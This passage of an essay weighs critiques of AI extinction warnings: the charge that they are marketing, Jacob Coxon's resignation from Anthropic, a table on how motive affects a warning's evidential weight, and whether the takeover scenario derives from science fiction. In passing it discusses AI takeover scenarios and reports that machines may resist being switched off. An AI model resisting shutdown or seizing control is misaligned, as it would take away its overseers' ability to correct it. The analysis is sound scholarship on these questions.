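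A better version of the charge concerns whether believers in the risk reached their views independently. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, argued in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that almost the whole AI safety community belongs to the rationalist community, and that its members' careers, fortunes and love affairs are all tied to it. He has joked to Becker that rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood. Agreement among a hundred people who read the same blogs and go to the same parties is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred strangers. This doesn't refute any of their arguments, but it gives outsiders a good reason not to judge the risk by how many of them believe in it.

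Greenwood (2026) makes the point as satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*. Greenwood imagines governments paying "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial hair" to study superintelligent dogs that sprout thumbs and fly drones into people, instead of paying aviation experts in khaki trousers to study drones hitting passenger jets. The satire is funny, and it is fair about who gets paid. But the joke depends on nobody trying to breed such dogs, whereas several of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

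### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

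Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but set out a plan under which the company would keep building, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

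Coxon had written that this was not a "marketing stunt", so he evidently expected the accusation. Some critics accepted that he meant it, while others looked into his past. Ben Goertzel, a long-time AI researcher rather than an outside critic, wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had worried about AI before he worked on it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and much of it gives priority to AI risk. Coxon had been a fellow at a London college that reportedly took money from the movement's funds, and in 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation close to it. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a believer who had gone into the industry and chosen his moment to leave. From the right, The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria, everyone else loses* criticized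 a "whistleblower" for never explaining how AI gets from hacking one website to destroying humanity, and raised the possibility of an ulterior motive.

The Daily Wire's complaint about the missing steps is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the ulterior motive. A critic who can show that the steps don't connect doesn't need to consider who paid for Coxon's studies.

### The warning as an advertisement

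Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by the writer Richard Seymour, uses the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour argues that saying a product could wipe out humanity also implies that it is astonishingly powerful and deserves enormous investment. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he thinks the fear still serves the companies, because people who see themselves as conscientious can use it to justify building the technology before someone worse does.

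Seymour also argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that believers slip from describing a regularity in its behaviour to treating a goal as the cause. This is a fair warning about loose language. But a thermostat will keep an oil furnace running all night if someone leaves a window open, whether or not it has internal goals. Whether a model's behaviour would be dangerous depends on how consistent it is, and people can measure that without settling what a goal is.

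Merchant argued in 2023 that talk of doom sells AI, and by September 2026 he thought that such talk was succeeding. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026), he wrote that the extinction narrative was overshadowing even Donald Trump's nationalist story about AI, in the week that Trump told the United Nations that the American government would rename the technology "super intelligence". Merchant recalls that the original name was also branding. The computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he needed money for a summer study in 1956, after a drier proposal had failed. This shows that researchers do sell their work, but a sales pitch can also be true, since the field McCarthy was promoting turned out to exist.

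In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025), the literary scholar O'Sullivan gives the fullest account of how warnings might serve power. He says that by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of public debate, executives make themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians", who are indispensable and need a great deal of capital and freedom to act. Each company, he argues, can justify moving quickly by pointing to a less careful rival, so that "Speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". He grants that the early theorists clarified real questions about control, but objects to what happened to their ideas once companies and governments took them up.

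His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Staff whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he returned, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and the directors who had tried to restrain him resigned. This shows that a company may abandon a promise to put safety first when it conflicts with making money, but not that the danger is imaginary. If superintelligence is dangerous, the board's inability to dismiss its chief executive is cause for alarm.

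The critics also disagree about what the companies would gain from talk of extinction. O'Sullivan thinks it helps them avoid regulation, while others think it helps them obtain regulation that small competitors can't afford. Each version is possible, but a theory that counts both more and less regulation as a success for the companies is hard to test. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) avoids this problem by arguing that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands, which could be true even if everyone involved were sincere. In the 1980s, the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same regulation. In his example, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol on Sundays.

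In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball argues instead that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god". Ball is wrong if he means that the industry invented the story, which is decades older than the companies, and he mentions Bostrom's book himself. But the presenter should have asked where the 10% came from, since an engineer who says that a bridge has a 10% chance of falling can usually show the calculation.

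### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026) says in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that many debates about AI are hard to resolve but this one isn't, and he gives three arguments.

The first is that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He adds that two of the three "godfathers" of modern AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger, and that Hinton left Google to do so. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

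The survey is good evidence against a plot but weaker evidence of danger. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who expects people to survive without much power could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. The results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents, gives a response rate of 15% and describes efforts to avoid attracting mainly worried people. One researcher who had taken part in an earlier survey told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it encouraged "baseless speculation" without naming a mechanism. Grace answered that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. Academics have interests too, as McCarthy's summer study shows, but it's hard to see what a professor gains by saying in an anonymous survey that the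 field may kill everyone.

The figures Alexander reports also don't compare academics with company staff, so they can't show that the two groups are equally worried, but his argument requires only that most of the worried people don't work for the companies. If that is true, the companies' marketing can't be the main reason for the worry, unless Ball is right that the industry has persuaded the academics as well. People who build these systems seem less likely than television presenters to take the industry's word for it.

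Alexander's second argument is that the executives said the same things before they had anything to sell. He points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about the danger between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could learn to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?"

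This refutes the idea that Amodei made up his fear to sell Claude. It doesn't explain why a company repeats a particular fear at a particular time. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and a person who has held a belief for thirteen years can still notice when it becomes useful. The story about Brockman also gives the critics some support, since it suggests that at least one of the people in charge judged safety proposals by whether they would bring in money.

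The third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that wants to look powerful can show off what its models have done without adding that they may kill its customers. The warnings can also hurt the company, as the bill that Sanders promised shows. How much they hurt depends on whether anyone will act on them, and Karpf, one of the critics, thinks sensible regulation will never come from the Trump administration. If executives think so too, they risk little by asking for regulation.

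### When a motive is evidence

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely a person would be to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
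| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 9% | 53% |

In the first row, the speaker would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, perhaps because it sells shares. The listener therefore learns nothing from it, and their belief stays at 10% rather than falling to zero. Similarly, a smoke alarm that rings every hour isn't evidence that your house is on fire or that it's safe. Concluding that there's no danger because the warning is uninformative would be the genetic fallacy.

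A critic could go further and argue that companies advertise imaginary dangers and hide real ones, as tobacco companies hid theirs. If a company would warn of a real danger 30% of the time and an imaginary one 60% of the time, a listener who thought the danger had a 10% chance of being real should lower that to about 5% after hearing the warning. This is the only version of the sales charge that counts against the danger itself. It does not easily explain warnings from people who have left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he thought this might cost him $2 million in shares. He says there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

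Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but a listener needs more than sincerity. Karpf says that these people do believe in the risk but that this is no reason for *us* to believe in it. By Goertzel's account, Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so he probably meant what he said. But if he was already convinced before he joined, he might well have raised the alarm whatever he found inside, which makes his warning less informative than it first seemed. It still has some value, because three years of working closely with the models could have reassured him and didn't. The labs also employ thousands of people, so one of them was likely to resign in alarm sooner or later even if there was nothing to fear.

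Outsiders may learn more from Hubinger's reply than from Coxon's posts. Hubinger's 10% estimate could advertise a very powerful product, but his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet is hard to read as advertising, because a company that sells itself as the careful one would like customers to think it has a plan.

The same test applies to the people making the accusation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), Tyler Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been promoting the claim that safety concerns are a "psyop". He accepts that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. LeCun's company gives him a reason to be calm, and Anthropic's share sale gives Amodei a reason to sound important, but none of these motives is evidence of what a machine would do.

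### Why they build it anyway

Many people find the companies' conduct more suspicious than their words. They ask why Amodei is making his product if he thinks it might kill everyone. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives "Is this some kind of death cult?" as the natural reaction to people who believe this and still proceed at full speed.

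The companies answer that someone will build the technology regardless. Suppose an executive thinks there's a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careless rival gets there first and a 15% chance if the executive's own company does. The executive could believe in the danger and still build, even though 15% is horrifying, so critics can't infer from the building that the fear is fake. But every company can make the same calculation, and each is likely to think of itself as the careful one. If their racing raises the danger for everyone, all of them could act on sincere fear and leave the world worse off than if none had.

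People who fear AI disagree bitterly about SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the policy of quitting a lab and telling the world why, which is roughly what Coxon did. Alexander opposes making it the main strategy. He wants to keep open the option of letting the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe, although he also supports a global pause. Buterin objects in his essay that this is in effect the same plan as that of nationalists who want America to dominate AI, since both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a simpler objection in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that."

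Cegłowski anticipated this in 2016, when he said that people who expect a machine to take over the world use this as a reason to take it over first, "to try to fix it before AI can break it". Graves replied that people interested in AI safety seemed no more likely than other programmers to seize power. That may be true of most of them, but Cegłowski was right that the belief could lead some people to build the thing they feared. This was his best prediction about the believers, but it doesn't support the hope that the danger is imaginary.

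### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Near the end of his talk, Cegłowski quotes a saying he attributes to John Rich, that if everyone thinks about the infinite and nobody fixes the drains, "many of us will die of cholera". He was referring to surveillance and the careless use of automated systems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI posed risks today, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that answers them. O'Sullivan lists Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices track their bathroom breaks, and moderators who watch videos of child abuse for low pay so that an AI can learn to filter them. He says that every moment people spend debating imaginary machines takes time away from addressing these harms.

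Graves thought that attention to one danger would draw attention to related ones. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether attention works in his way or in O'Sullivan's. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

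People were much more concerned about the immediate harms of AI than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the immediate harms, so their worry was not a fixed quantity.

That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, which says that hearing about extinction makes people forget about bias or surveillance. But the experiments tested the effect of a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also measured only what people said they cared about. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but money a foundation spends on one can't be spent on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

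O'Sullivan's case is mostly about institutions, so the experiments don't refute it. His own evidence is mixed. He cites an American executive order that imposed its strictest requirements on developers of the largest models, but Trump had revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. Britain did set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. His third example, the European Union's AI Act, covers present harms such as discrimination at length, and he acknowledges that it attempts to regulate them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

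Even if attention to both present harms and the risk from superintelligence has grown, attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition. O'Sullivan says that young researchers go where the money and prestige are, which is plausible, and a study of grants and hiring could show how many would otherwise have worked on present harms. But the two causes may help each other in at least one dispute, the one over data centres. Karpf thinks that superintelligence is a fantasy and that the people who fear it are ideologues, but he wants to slow the industry down by fighting its data centres, and he tells readers to use warnings about superintelligence as another argument for doing so.

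## The objection that the scenario is science fiction

Karpf calls superintelligence a fantasy, and several fiction writers agree. One of them, Ted Chiang, told TIME in 2023 that the more speculative talk about AI risk seemed to him to have more in common with science fiction than with fact. He said a computer that makes itself superintelligent was "a really interesting story idea", but it was "just jarring" to hear people discuss it as something that will happen.

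Novelists have a professional reason for this suspicion, because they know how writers choose plots. Nautilus quotes the American novelist Lois McMaster Bujold, who thinks science fiction is useful for brainstorming but that the fiction part "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving". A machine that seizes the world over a weekend gives a writer a villain, a deadline and a hero whom nobody believes, while there is little drama in a committee noticing a problem with a machine and replacing it a few months later. Writers will therefore produce far more stories about takeovers, whichever outcome is more likely, and a novelist who hears an engineer forecast a takeover may recognise the techniques of fiction in it.

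This is real expertise about stories, but it doesn't show how likely the events in them are. Detective novels greatly exaggerate the number of murders in English villages, yet such murders do occasionally happen, and finding out how often requires crime figures.

### Old novels as plans

Charles Stross made a different complaint in a November 2023 talk in Stuttgart. MetaFilter's *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023) quotes him as promising to explain why he and other science fiction authors are "terrible guides to the future". The title comes from a joke by the writer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a tech company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

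Stross expands on this in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying...*. Elon Musk wants to colonise Mars, Jeff Bezos wants giant orbital habitats, and Mark Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on a virtual world taken from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Stross says novelists are entertainers trying to earn a living, and any foresight they show is "strictly coincidental". He compares science fiction to a language model trained on the output of earlier language models, because each generation of writers reworks the last one's material, including its prejudices.

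Stross blames the same reading habits for the fear of AI. The blog post *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) quotes a passage about that month's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the hype of AI marketers "collided with the Rationalist obsession". But the joke about the Torment Nexus fits people who build a machine they fear, and there are plenty of them among the heads of AI companies. It doesn't fit people who are only afraid of AI, because readers who repeat a novelist's warning about a machine have understood the book.

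The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in *In defense of science fiction*. He went through Stross's list and found hardly any technologies that fiction had presented as warnings. Mars colonies and longer lives mostly appear in hopeful books, and fictional AIs include R2-D2 as well as the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Smith also noticed that Stross changes his argument halfway through. Stross first says that billionaires misread warnings as plans. He later says that they absorbed the right-wing ideas with which early editors such as Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell filled the genre, which would mean that they understood the books.

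Smith suspects that people choose the science fiction that suits the politics they already have, since anyone who reads widely will find socialist writers as well as libertarian ones. One of Stross's own examples supports Smith's suspicion. Musk lands rockets on barges named after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels about a socialist utopia, but the novels don't appear to have made him a socialist. Critics of Silicon Valley also disagree about what tech leaders get wrong when they read science fiction. Boucher and McAvan (2026) describe a general agreement that the billionaires have turned dystopias into utopias, but they also quote Sam Freedman, who says that tech leaders regard cyberpunk's dystopias as prophecies of a world they must escape.

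Stross still has a good point after Smith's reply, which is that novelists don't have to check whether an invention would work or what it would do to people outside the plot. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) reports that Musk told Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real". He was borrowing a goal from people who had never had to test it. Nobody has tested R2-D2 either, so a hopeful engineer thinking of that friendly robot has no better evidence than a frightened one thinking of *The Terminator*.

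### Harper and the panic of the 1920s

Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College and researches the history of fears about human extinction, makes a milder version of the charge. In *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?*, an interview with Sean Illing of Vox, he said Silicon Valley was in the grip of "a science fiction ideology" and tended to think about AI through films like *The Matrix*, although he believes AI carries real risks. He also warned about the term "existential risk", which scholars apply to anything that permanently keeps humanity from fulfilling its potential. For some of them that includes never colonising space, so someone who calls AI an existential risk may not be predicting that anyone will die.

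Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, compared the present mood to that of the 1920s. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out humanity because "they hate us as they hate everything human". When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, it so alarmed a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, that he set out to build benevolent robots to prevent that outcome. Winston Churchill, H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane all wrote that new weapons might drive humanity extinct. Harper concluded that people have long predicted doom and "we don't appear to be very good at it".

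But if a prediction of extinction had ever come true, Harper would not have been there to write the essay. Every surviving civilisation therefore has a perfect record of false alarms of extinction, whether the dangers were tiny or considerable. Some of the predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Harper himself points out that governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons less than a year after Churchill's warning.

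Harper objects to certainty and despair, but he doesn't use the history to dismiss the danger. He wants governments to treat AI as an urgent public priority. Responding to a thread Harper posted on social media, Smith found it strange that Harper attacked people who worry about AI catastrophe while himself calling AI "potentially apocalyptic". One of Smith's readers added that Harper thinks fiction is too weak to help with climate change but strong enough to inspire terrible inventions. Those two views can both be true, because a novel might inspire a dozen engineers without changing how a billion people heat their homes.

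### What the argument owes to fiction

The superintelligence argument draws partly on science fiction, as its founders admitted. I. J. Good thought it curious that people so seldom discussed an intelligence explosion outside the genre. In a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Around the same time, Arthur C. Clarke published "Dial F for Frankenstein", a story in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, one of Clarke's characters wonders whether the new mind will be "friendly — hostile — indifferent". Bostrom later made the possibility of an indifferent AI famous with his paperclip example.

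Good seems to have got the idea of an intelligence explosion mainly from machines, though. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that Good traced his 1965 paper to his interest in artificial neural networks. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early network that learned to recognise simple patterns. Barrat presents this as the origin of the idea, but that can't be right, because Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Good describing the same "explosion" in 1959. Muehlhauser also quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Good and Turing had talked about intelligent machines while breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, so Turing is at least as likely a source as any novelist.

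Good had become gloomier by 1998. In a biographical note from that year, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that the word "survival" in his famous first sentence, about the survival of man, should be "extinction". He added that man would probably "construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Nearly twenty years later, Chiang used almost the same words against people who believe in the danger.

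Vernor Vinge drew heavily on fiction in his 1993 paper, suggesting that science fiction writers had been the first to feel the Singularity coming. They used to set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but when they tried to work out the near future carefully, they met "an opaque wall". Vinge treated this difficulty in plotting novels as a symptom of a coming event, and it may have been one, but the writers may also have just run out of ideas.

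Vinge cited fiction alongside research. To illustrate how the great change might take only hours, he referred readers to a story by Greg Bear. Nobody can yet estimate how fast self-improvement would go, and Vinge used the story in place of an estimate. Elsewhere he was more careful and gave arguments that don't depend on fiction. He mentioned stories in which laws forbid thinking machines, then argued that such laws would fail because the advantages of automation are so great that someone else would build the machines. He admired Isaac Asimov's idea of building rules into robots but expected robots with strict rules to lose out to robots without them.

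Yudkowsky grew up on science fiction, took the word "Singularity" from Vinge for the name of his institute, and later wrote a very long Harry Potter fan fiction to teach his ideas about reasoning. Čapek's robots hate people, but Yudkowsky departed from the genre by arguing for years that the danger from AI has nothing to do with hatred.

Optimism about AI has the same origins. Henry Farrell, on his blog Programmable Mutter, traces both sides of Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI to Vinge's essay. If an origin in science fiction discredits the fear that AI will destroy us, it must also discredit the hope that AI will cure death, and perhaps the business plans based on that hope.

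### Greg Egan's satire

The Australian novelist Greg Egan has been unusually hard on AI risk believers, many of whom love his books. Yudkowsky called Egan's *Permutation City* the best science fiction book ever written, and said that *Diaspora* had affected his whole "train of thought about the Singularity". Both remarks appear in a review that a LessWrong user posted under the title *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*. (SIAI was the old name of MIRI, and Overcoming Bias was the blog where Yudkowsky wrote with Robin Hanson.)

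In the novel *Zendegi* (2010), a man named Nate Caplan announces that his IQ is 160, offers half a million dollars to be the first person whose mind is copied into a computer, and says he can be reached through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. A group called the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project plans to build an AI that will design its own successor, which will design another, until a being of "truly God-like powers" emerges within weeks or perhaps hours. A billionaire hoping for immortality leaves the Project his fortune, and after his death it spends five billion dollars on "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

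The reviewer thought the satire rather feeble and unlikely to hurt anyone, and LessWrong readers mostly seemed amused or puzzled. Some were puzzled because Egan also warns in the novel that brain-like AI could be a moral disaster, which was close to their own view. *Zendegi* is weak as an argument against the intelligence explosion because Egan chose to make the Project fail, and another novelist could choose to make the machine work.

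Egan returned to the subject in "Death and the Gorgon" (2024), in which a charity called Optimized Giving appears to be recruiting dying people as assassins and paying them by having their heads frozen. The narrator dismisses the believers' worries, including AIs that conquer the world, as "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction". A member of the community who thinks it deserves satire wrote a long reply on LessWrong, *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*. The reviewer recalls that effective altruist organisations took money from Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, and accepts that money had corrupted the movement.

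The reviewer also credits Egan with one serious argument. The heroine compares people who think they control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who imagines beating the speed of light by twirling a rope millions of miles long. The rope wouldn't transmit the twirl, and a charity's influence may not reach the distant future either. But the reviewer objects that most of the story is dismissal and that Egan should know that "science fiction authors having written about an idea does not make the idea false".

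On the reviewer's reading of *Schild's Ladder* (2002), Egan seems to think that a machine could surpass human general intelligence only in speed and memory. Even if true, that is little comfort, since the software people in *Diaspora* live 800 times faster than people with bodies and could do a year's thinking in 11 hours. They are peaceful, but the reviewer points out that they could surely have won a war.

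### A genre that disagrees with itself

Science fiction novelists would presumably agree that the danger is imaginary if knowing the genre were enough to show it. In 2013, after an article in Aeon warned about advanced AI, the website SF Signal asked a group of them about the danger. Gizmodo's *Science fiction authors decide* reports that most of the answers were critical and some a bit dismissive. Neal Asher said that a vast intelligence wouldn't achieve much if it couldn't pick up a screwdriver. Karl Schroeder said that people worried about AI had imagined artificial intelligence but not "Artificial Desire". He argued that once engineers can choose what a machine wants, a selfish AI is "a completely avoidable design failure".

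Other members of the panel were worried. James K. Decker thought that a machine told to maximise human happiness might immobilise everyone and run a current through their pleasure centres. Guy Haley was more afraid of unthinking machines that can't be stopped, like the brooms in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. He presented this as a different fear from that of a clever machine, but it is nearly the same scenario as the paperclip factory.

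Like Pinker and Russell, Schroeder and Decker disagree about how hard it is to give a machine the right goals. Schroeder is correct that Artificial Desire would solve the problem, but he assumes that engineers will know how to make it, and skill at writing fiction doesn't help anyone judge whether they will. Vinge, who knew the genre as well as any of them, wrote that the Singularity could result in the physical extinction of humanity, and thought that might not be the scariest possibility.

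By 2026 some novelists were more worried about their own influence. In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026) asked Chiang how to write about artificial minds without helping to persuade the public that Silicon Valley is about to build one. She says that when she mentions a fictional AI, people ask what she is saying about ChatGPT, and usually she isn't saying anything about it. Chiang answered that no writer can guarantee being understood and that "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading", and he gave Elon Musk as an example.

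He suggested that writers could set their stories in the distant future, an alternate past or an invented world, or explain the science of the fictional AI so carefully that nobody could mistake it for a chatbot. They could also attack real AI, for example with a story about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.

Anders compares self-aware computers to faster-than-light travel and time travel, which writers use freely and which "nobody expects to become real any time soon". The comparison assumes that self-aware computers are just as remote, which is the point in dispute. Physicists have strong reasons to think that nothing can travel faster than light, but no known law rules out a thinking machine, and some of the people building AI expect one soon. Her worry is also mainly about sentience, which a machine might not need to be dangerous.

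Jo Lindsay Walton has nearly the opposite complaint, that science fiction writers rarely write about real AI. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), Walton looked at about a decade of the genre, especially short stories, and found authors still asking whether a machine can feel, fall in love or rebel. Few were interested in machine learning, the method behind nearly all recent progress. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning", for example, is about robots who build a space elevator and then revolt.

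This weakens the claim that the fear of AI comes from novels. MIRI's current argument depends on the fact that developers can't see what goals their training produces in AI systems. Walton's survey suggests that novelists have written little about this problem, so people who worry about it probably learned of it from engineers.

### What an origin can show

Rejecting a prediction because it first appeared in fiction is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs long before anyone could build one. Accepting a claim because of its origin is the same mistake, so I. J. Good's years working with Turing at Bletchley Park don't make him right about the intelligence explosion.

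The origin of a belief does matter when it is the belief's only support. Someone might think quicksand kills a lot of people, then realise they learned this entirely from adventure films. This doesn't show that the belief is false, but they no longer have a reason to hold it and should go back to not knowing.

Some parts of the superintelligence argument do better on this test than others. The claim that a machine might resist being switched off is familiar from *2001*, but Russell's coffee robot and experiments on real models support it independently of the film. The claim that everything could change within hours does much worse, because people have arguments for it but no measurements to back them up. A reader who finds it natural has reason to wonder how much of that feeling comes from Bear, Vinge and the cinema. Novelists who call the scenario science fiction are most likely to be right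 about this claim.

Fiction can also explain why people thought of one danger and not another. Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction can limit researchers' imagination by making certain ideas attractive "regardless of their validity" and crowding out alternatives. Walton lists harms that look nothing like a robot uprising, such as surveillance, the loss of skills when people hand their work to machines, and automated decisions that nobody can explain. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore is interested in how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, questions that robot stories usually skip.

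Vinge thought that people working closely with computers might reach superhuman intelligence more easily than a machine alone, and in his paper he proposed research projects to pursue this, including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. Few people remember this part of the paper, perhaps because such a team is less frightening than a superhuman machine.

The critics also draw on fiction. Stross, whom Willison quotes on his weblog, says that the 21st century feels like "a bad cyberpunk novel from the 1980s". In *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (2026), Farrell summarises an essay he wrote with Dan Wang for the *Financial Times*, which argues that Silicon Valley dreams of Asimov and Clarke while the real future looks more like Dick, with his deranged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious. Dick may well be the better guide, but Farrell and Wang would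 have to show this from what billionaires and machines are doing. Anyone who fears superintelligence has to argue from the same kind of evidence.

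## Whether a plausible story is a probable one

Critics who call a takeover scenario science fiction often mean that it is hard to believe. Both sides of the dispute appeal to narrative plausibility, which is how believable a scenario's events feel as a story. Pinker quotes a scenario because he expects readers to find it ridiculous, while Yudkowsky and Soares tell one to help readers picture the danger. Psychologists showed in the early 1980s that this feeling is a poor guide to probability, since adding a detail can make a story feel more likely even though it cannot make the story more probable.

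### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

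This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a detailed event more probable than a less detailed event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman wondered whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, so they tried plainer wordings on new groups. Even when the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% made the mistake. So did 36% of a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. But when the researchers left out the description and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got it right. The students seem to have judged how well Linda fitted each statement, which is easier than judging how probable it was.

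Stories about the future are also persuasive because one event causes the next. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

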